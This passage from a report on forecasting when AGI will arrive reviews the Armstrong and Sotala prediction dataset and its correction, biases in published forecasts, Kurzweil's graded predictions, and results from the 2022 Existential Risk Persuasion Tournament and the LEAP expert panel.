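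Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "2020 to 2060" would become 2040, and if a predictor gave a year with 50% probability, he used that year. When a source reported the views of several experts, he used the median expert's. He did not adjust the dates of predictions of slightly subhuman or superhuman AI, and he used his judgement to interpret phrases such as "during this century". This method makes the predictions comparable but discards any uncertainty the predictors expressed.

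The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts weren't predicting well. They also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The data didn't support the first, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy fell within five years of the author's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert.

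The charts of expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, and so did a chart of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failed predictions.

The comparison with past failures is weaker than it sounds, since it rests on a resemblance judged by eye across 15 cases. Only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were unlikely to include distant dates. Also, only a third of predictions fell within a single ten-year band.

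Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the charts. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it. A person predicting the arrival of AGI may never learn whether the prediction was right. They add that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress that comes from more work and money, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Extrapolating a trend to AGI is justified only if the forecaster can show that no new ideas are needed.

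### The misread column

The public spreadsheet of predictions behind Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had no column separating experts from non-experts. Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting research group AI Impacts, worked out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala had used a column headed "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how a prediction had been reached. It marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained intuition or on a non-expert's deference to experts. The column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts.

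An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was one of the "experts". Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Good each appeared in both groups because they had explained only some of their predictions. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, so the column carried some information, but she thought it too unreliable to support a conclusion about experts.

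Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, which Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, attributed to a misunderstanding between them about what the data meant. He maintained that other evidence still supported their broader conclusion that AI experts are bad at predicting timelines: experts disagree widely, many old predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise gives little reason to expect skill at this task.

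If forecasters name dates spread over a century, most of them must be wrong by decades, but their combined distribution could still be informative. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) makes this argument and judges AI forecasts less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

The withdrawn claim is still cited despite the correction. Armstrong and Sotala had already repeated it in their 2014 follow-up paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In April 2026, ten years after Grace's post, Sarma and colleagues quoted the original wording as evidence in their review for RAND. Their main point, that nobody has a record on AGI itself, doesn't depend on the withdrawn claim.

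Grace offered a better comparison that sorts the predictors by occupation. The table combines figures from three sources. The medians come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and are based on the first year in which each person seemed to think human-level AI would be more likely than not. The last two columns come from Armstrong's reanalysis, which Grace published with her correction.

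| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date, since 2000 | Said 10–25 years | Said over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The percentages appear to cover a larger set that includes older predictions, since 27% and 23% can't both be shares of sixteen people. With groups this small, one more opinion could move a median by years. Still, people working on AGI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside the field were the most pessimistic.

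This doesn't show who was right, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. The medians are surprisingly close to those in today's dispute. The AGI researchers' median of 2033 is about the same as Eli Lifland's current median, and the other AI researchers' median of 2051 is one year from the LEAP experts' median.

### Who enters the field and which dates get published

AI Impacts suggests that the published dates would be too early even if every forecaster were sincere, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, uses the gaps between the groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on this bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers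 and outsiders. But specialists might expect AGI sooner because they know more, and the data can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of optimism. AI Impacts acknowledges this but still expects the bias to amount to decades.

The second reason is that predictions of early AGI are more likely to be published. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to want that book. Even a careful collector can miss predictions of later dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between Kurzweil, who said a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who said it wouldn't. The original database included a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys,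 which people can answer without having a striking opinion, and estimates that this bias shifts the median by less than a decade.

The predictions in the database are not independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Fame also distorts the record. When Armstrong posted the 2014 paper online, a commenter objected that experts who had made cautious claims in the 1960s would never have become famous enough to feature in it. Armstrong called this a very valid point, but replied that conference polls, where fame plays no part, seem to show overconfidence too.

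### Sceptics who were wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He said that early successes led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he expected the optimism of the day to end the same way. He also predicted that the ambiguity of language and the importance of context would cause computers great trouble. His claims and the reasons he gave for them were correct.

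Dreyfus suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do. He asked what researchers could now do and answered "Nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". He thought they would eventually have to consider machines that weren't digital. Digital computers now play chess better than any human, and language models cope with much of the ambiguity that he considered an obstacle. Dreyfus forecast the next ten years well but not the next sixty, so a sceptic can have a strong short-term record and still be wrong about what computers can eventually do.

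Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in the 1960s, but he says he can't be confident of that. It is easy to overestimate how obvious the better forecaster would have looked at the time.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, told *Wired* that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional, though he added that he disliked making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

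Short-timeline writers like this story, but it comes from a single game. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* covers many separate milestones that AI researchers had dated. The scorer judged that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The researchers seemed to have some idea of which areas would move fastest. Shuffling their dates at random among the milestones would have given a worse Brier score, 0.31, which the scorer took as slight evidence in their favour.

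### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known futurist in the database, is unusual because he made enough dated predictions for others to grade. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 in detail. For the 2014 paper, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh split that description into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who each graded at least ten. Because 2009 was clearly an approximate date, a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

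The volunteers made 531 assessments. They marked 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify 11%. So Kurzweil got about 42% right, or 48% excluding the unclassifiable answers. A second group of volunteers, whose work was neither blinded nor randomised, was harsher and marked 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct in one review and 127 out of 147 in another.

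How good 42% is depends on how surprising the statements were in 1999. Armstrong and his co-authors thought it impressive because many of the statements were specific. But Kurzweil attached no probabilities, and no rival forecaster answered the same 172 questions, so his score can't be compared with anyone else's. He did worse on the same book's predictions for 2019. When Armstrong ran a similar exercise on those, assessors judged more than half of them false.

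The paper rates Kurzweil's method as more trustworthy than his judgement. The trends in computing power that he extrapolated mostly held, but he graded his own predictions generously, which suggests that he doesn't learn much from his errors. In 1999, his date of 2029 for a machine passing the Turing test was thirty years away, which would have put him in the long-timeline camp as this report defines it. He has kept that date, and it now looks like a short-timeline forecast.

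### What the old failures imply for today's short camp

Under Elga's rule, an onlooker should ask how reliable the people now in dispute are. Simon's errors would reduce his own weight in the Bayesian formula but not Daniel Kokotajlo's, unless the onlooker had reason to think the two share a fault.

Because AGI has not arrived, every forecast that it would arrive before 2026 has been wrong. This would be true whether AGI were going to arrive in 2029 or in 2070, so we can't judge from these failures alone which date is more likely.

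The list can show how easily experts become optimistic when AGI is far off, which affects how much weight their optimism deserves. Suppose an onlooker starts with a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. She thinks there is a 90% chance that prominent researchers would be forecasting it if it were that close, and a 30% chance that they would be forecasting it even if it were not. Hearing their forecasts should raise her probability to 43%. If she then reads about the 1960s and raises the 30% to 50%, she should end up at 31%. The old failures make the short camp's forecasts weaker evidence, but those forecasts still raise her probability above 20%. Even that adjustment may be too large, because the 1960s were a single episode involving a few people who knew one another.

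Any argument that the short-timeline camp shares the early researchers' fault has to rest on the methods of the two groups. The early researchers had little data to extrapolate, and some believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Computers mastered chess without becoming generally intelligent. A long-timeline forecaster can argue that the short-timeline camp is repeating this mistake when it treats success on benchmarks as a sign that general ability is near.

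The short camp can reply that its members now extrapolate measured trends and publish interim forecasts, which is closer to what Armstrong and Sotala recommended, and that present systems are much less narrow than a chess program. Sarma and colleagues report competent performance in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, though they also note failures on unfamiliar kinds of task. Armstrong and Sotala asked of older extrapolations whether reaching AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. That question still applies, and the failures of the 1960s don't settle it.

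Selection effects carry over more directly, because they don't depend on who the forecasters are. People who run or join AGI companies are probably more optimistic than equally informed people who don't, so their dates deserve some discount. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts this but says these insiders have been "among the most right about recent progress", even if too optimistic. It expects progress to take longer than they predict, perhaps by only a few years.

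The discount for optimism fits some members of the camp better than others. Forecasts in surveys of the wider field have also moved earlier, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) sampled from everyone who had published at leading conferences, not from AGI enthusiasts. It is even harder to attribute Kokotajlo's and Lifland's short timelines to natural optimism, since both started out with long ones.

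## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike the early AI researchers, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave probabilities on a shared set of questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions about threats to humanity and nearer-term developments, such as AI benchmark scores and the price of clean hydrogen.

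The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said they did this because some earlier writers who estimated "risk from AI" meant that AI would annoy people, while others meant that it would kill everyone. Some XPT questions therefore came with three pages of explanation.

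In a September 2025 post announcing the first scores, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Several of its earlier posts swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the later count must be right. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

They were also an unusual sample of experts. When the institute published *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), readers drew figures from the tournament's full report showing that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken existential risk seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The XPT's AI experts may therefore differ a good deal from typical AI researchers.

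### Four stages and two kinds of payment

Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Each team wrote up its members' reasons for their forecasts, and the institute gave prizes for good write-ups, so participants had a reason to persuade others as well as to be right. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

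Organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve soon, but they can't wait until 2100 to pay for a forecast about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discussed this problem shortly before the tournament. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, and those whose predictions were closest to the groups' actual forecasts earned the highest scores.

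A reciprocal score measures how well someone predicts other people's opinions, so it isn't a track record of predicting events. It indicates accuracy only if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. Hadshar cites evidence that they do on short-range questions but says it is unclear whether they do on long-range ones.

Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score put it at 0.088%. This may not be a good reason to trust the sceptics, because the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may already have known each other's views.

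The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' predictive skill, and reports that the two sides failed to converge. After four months, the median expert still put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime, and another doubted that comment threads could change minds on such complicated subjects.

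### The four AI benchmarks

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| Question | What it measures | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
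|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving competition-style mathematics problems, mostly at high-school level, each with one exact answer | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, tested with multiple-choice questions | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reaching the gold-medal standard in the leading contest for school pupils, which sets six problems that need full proofs | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

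For the first three outcomes, participants forecast a range of possible scores. The table presumably shows the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. If so, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts. The fourth outcome was an event that happened in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level.

Experts came closer on all four outcomes, giving them an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. In a Bayesian update that started with equal weight on each group, the four likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, leaving the superforecasters with less than 2% of the weight.

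That number is far too large, because the four questions largely reflect the same surprise about AI progress. The formula also requires the probability that each group gave to the actual score, while the published figures for the first three questions appear to give the probability of that score or higher. Forecasters who spread their probability more widely will look better on that measure whenever the result is unexpectedly high, even if they were no better at predicting the actual score.

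The experts did badly too. Their four probabilities give an average Brier score of about 0.58, and the superforecasters' give about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Although this record is good evidence that the experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, it does little to show that they could foresee AI progress.

The resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress, but the institute's summary gives no probabilities for them. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, and the median expert predicted $60 million. The superforecasters' figure was already too low by the summer of 2023. They had also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Both errors were in the same direction as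 the four benchmark results.

### All 38 questions together

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament. A forecaster 0.18 standard deviations above the middle of the field would be at about the 57th percentile.

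The experts did worse than the superforecasters on other questions, including some on climate technology, where both groups were much too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

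The AI and climate results suggest that people who specialise in a technology may expect it to advance quickly, which makes their forecasts less accurate when it stalls and more accurate when it takes off. If so, the AI experts' good results reflect AI's rapid progress between 2022 and 2025 more than the experts' judgement. But the climate and AI forecasts came largely from different people, so climate specialists' mistakes about hydrogen aren't a reason to discount the AI experts' forecasts of AI.

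For an outsider deciding whom to trust about AGI, the AI questions matter more than the overall tie, because two groups can be equally reliable on one subject but not on another. Focusing on the AI questions would also have been reasonable before anyone knew the results, so it is less suspect than picking whichever subset happened to favour one side.

### Individuals against simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical forecasting rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended a line through recent data. On average, individual experts and superforecasters beat neither rule.

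This result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or about quantities that change slowly. "No change" is an excellent forecast in both cases, but it would have been a poor one for AI benchmarks, where scores climbed steeply. The comparison also doesn't show that skill is worthless, since well-educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

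The short-timeline camp relies heavily on trend extrapolation. The method's success across the 38 questions gives some general support to forecasters who continue a measured trend when they have no strong reason to expect a break. That success doesn't show whether the trends that short-timeline forecasters extrapolate lead to AGI, and the institute's published comparison has no separate result for AI.

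The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, because people err in different directions and the median discards the extremes. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat a prediction of "no change", but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

On the full set of questions, combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so it would have helped an onlooker far more than working out which group to believe. The four AI benchmarks are an exception. Nearly everyone underestimated progress on them, so taking the median couldn't remove the shared error, and giving the experts more weight would have helped.

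### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The XPT aimed in part to find out whether good short-run forecasters hold distinctive views about the distant future. If the most accurate participants had all given low estimates of existential risk, that would have been some reason for others to lower theirs. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

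Superforecasters estimated much lower risks than experts did but were about equally accurate, which made this result likely. Any correlation would have had to come mostly from differences within each group.

How much the null result rules out depends on how well 38 questions measure skill. The institute's finding is consistent with a modest relationship hidden by luck. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better forecasters do tend to give lower risks, with a true correlation of 0.2 in size, and that only 30% of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill. The correlation one would expect to observe is then

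0.2 × √0.3 ≈ 0.11

With 169 people, chance alone would regularly produce correlations between −0.15 and 0.15, so a correlation of 0.11 could not be distinguished from chance. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.27, well outside that range. On these assumptions, the results rule out a strong link between accuracy and beliefs about risk but not a weak one.

Short-run scores might also fail to separate the participants because the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report this finding in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. Whatever the cause, two people who make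 the same forecasts for 2024 will earn the same score for that year, even if they disagree widely about 2100.

A follow-up study, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, looked for short-term questions that would settle the disagreement about AI risk. Of its 22 participants, one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. Both groups considered questions that would be resolved by 2030 and said how each possible answer would change their minds. The best question was expected to close about one percentage point of the gap. The two sides mostly agreed about the next few years, and they understood each other's arguments well.

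### Does any of this test timelines?

The published correlations concern risk, and the institute's summary reports no equivalent test for AGI dates. Forecasts of the two are related. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, up from 0.225% without that condition. But people who disagree about risk can still agree about timelines. In the follow-up study, the worried group and the sceptics gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. A null result for risk therefore doesn't establish a null result for timelines.

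The XPT did ask about AGI. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Another asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports, which show which group had the earlier dates.

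| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The group with the earlier dates also did better on the four AI benchmarks, which is weak evidence for shorter timelines. The two groups' dates, 2046 and 2060, were 24 and 38 years away in 2022, so both groups belonged to the long-timeline camp as this report defines it, and the tournament mainly compared different long timelines. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question. One team's notes mention a few forecasters whose median was within a decade. Comparing their scores with everyone else's would test the two camps more directly, but the evidence would be weak with so few people.

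The participants' forecasts also depended on the wording of the question. In the tournament, the median forecast was a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters who had spent months on these questions gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, a lower probability despite the extra twenty years. The survey used a stricter definition, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy as deeply as if it could.

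Ajeya Cotra's model connects short-run misses to timelines more directly. It estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, and when someone could afford it. That date depends on the price of computation, the most a developer will spend, and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares superforecasters' forecasts of all three with Cotra's and finds large differences. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gives about a 20% chance that the necessary computation is affordable by 2050, compared with about 46% in Cotra's 2020 version.

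Since superforecasters underestimated both spending and the computation a dollar would buy in 2024, correcting those two figures would bring the model's dates forward. Most of the difference from Cotra, however, comes from how fast each expected prices to fall and budgets to grow after 2025, which the 2024 outcomes test only indirectly. The superforecasters also didn't take their dates from the model. In the later survey, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.8%, while their own inputs implied about 35%. Many of them evidently doubted that affordable computation would be enough, and some team notes explicitly argue that AGI would need a breakthrough that larger models could not supply.

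According to the participants' explanations in the notes, forecasters with short timelines projected recent progress forward, while those with long timelines pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. So in 2022 the superforecasters were already citing the failed forecasts described in the previous section as a reason to expect late dates. On the four benchmarks, however, projecting the recent trend gave more accurate forecasts.

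### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Making Bostrom the judge allows the question to be resolved even though AGI has no agreed definition, but it means forecasters have to predict his judgment as well as progress in AI. He might withhold the label from a system that most people call AGI, or grant it early.

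If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the outcome will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1, because the experts gave it a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91), which would hardly change how much weight anyone gives each group. The 9% came from five people, and using the 3% from all experts would reduce the first ratio to 3 to 1.

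A "no" would be stronger evidence against forecasters outside the tournament who expected AGI sooner. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record, gave a 31% chance to AGI by 2030, defining it by a demanding Turing test. If they had given the same probability on the Bostrom question, a "no" would favour the superforecasters over them by about 1.4 to 1. Against someone who gave 50%, the ratio would be about 2 to 1.

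Other questions due that year cover US spending on computer research, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and labour force participation across the richer countries. The answers will help test the long camp's objection that benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to use the 2030 results to check whether people who forecast well two or three years ahead still do so at five to eight years, the range in which the short camp's dates for AGI begin to fall.

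## Expert panels and surveys scored in 2025 and 2026

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts just before ChatGPT came out, so their errors about AI may all reflect one surprise. Forecasters in 2025 already knew about ChatGPT, so if they still underestimated progress, bad luck is a less convincing explanation. The best test is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median forecasters belong to the long-timeline camp.

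### Who is on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys, but the pace has been a little slower. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave, which the panel had reached by August 2026.

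At its launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the US population. Policy specialists are the largest expert group, so LEAP's "median expert" is not a typical AI researcher.

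This matters little, because the expert groups gave similar answers in the first three waves. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of groups on questions about AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that superforecasters and experts again mostly agreed in the fourth wave, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

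Experts disagreed much more within professions than between them. The most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of unsolved mathematics questions) by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Comparing professions is therefore of little use for judging the two camps. Comparing the scores of panellists with early AGI dates to those of panellists with late ones would be more useful. The institute has said it looks forward to identifying its most accurate forecasters and seeing what else they believe, but it does not seem to have published such scores by December 2026.

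### Forecasts against outcomes

The nearest substitute comes from Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October. He chose the questions and did not calculate Brier or log scores, and the result supports his side of the dispute. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

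| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | Median expert: 14% for 2026 | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Task length that AI completes four times in five | Medians for the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd, "more bullish than most": 32% for the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
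| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | Median expert: 4% for 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro result comes from only fifteen problems. The benchmark's problem set changes over time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the fifteen hard problems (33%) in the set for the third quarter of 2025. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each. The median forecast of 14% therefore amounted to about two problems. GPT-5.2 had already matched the experts' forecast of 33% for the end of 2030.

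The same reader noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the jump in the best score suggests. That is a fair point about AI progress, but the forecast was still too low, because the institute had asked for the best single model's score. Luck is unlikely to explain the miss, since a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of fifteen problems only about one time in twenty.

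Todd reports a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't say which problem set it refers to. It would equal eight problems out of fifteen. It may come from another quarter's problems or from another model's attempt at the same ones, so the two figures shouldn't be read as a rise from 33% to 53%. Both are well above the median expert's forecast.

The forecasts of task length came closer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the eighth LEAP survey wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implied that this length would double roughly every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added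 an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

That one result passed the public's median and came within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months left. A few panellists may have seen it before they answered. Todd forecast six hours for the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, the outcome will be about 1.7 times what the experts and superforecasters expected.

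According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expects models to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did in 2022, but they now expect faster progress on this question.

The largest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of LEAP's experts, and 6% of the public, had expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. The best score reached 40% before the end of 2025, already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. He forecast 97% for 2030, and by September 2026 AI was within three points of that figure.

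Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when progress was closer to multiplicative, so he should have treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 20%. The second mistake would explain much of the LiveCodeBench Pro miss. Going from one problem in fifteen (about 7%) to 14% takes about one doubling, and going to 33% takes a little over two.

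### Use, revenue and the wider economy

Long-timeline forecasters often reply that benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability, so the forecasts of use and revenue are a better test of their view. LEAP defined AI-assisted work by a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study or a similar one, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a prediction market built on the same question. The study had put the share of US work hours at about 4.1% in November 2024, so the experts' forecast of 4% for 2025 implied no growth, although they expected 8% by 2027 and 18% by 2030. Actual use grew by more than a third. The two companies also passed the superforecasters' year-end revenue forecast by July.

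Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This success is weak evidence for trusting one camp over the other, because people in both predicted it. When two forecasters give an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio between their forecasts is 1, however accurate they were.

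The economic forecasts that would distinguish one forecaster from another are about later decades. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group surveyed expected annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically assume for the medium run. These respondents also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4% a year, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, some ten million jobs, to AI. So a forecaster who is wrong about how fast AI improves could still keep modest forecasts for the economy.

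In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that AI handled with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. He had little comparable data from Anthropic.

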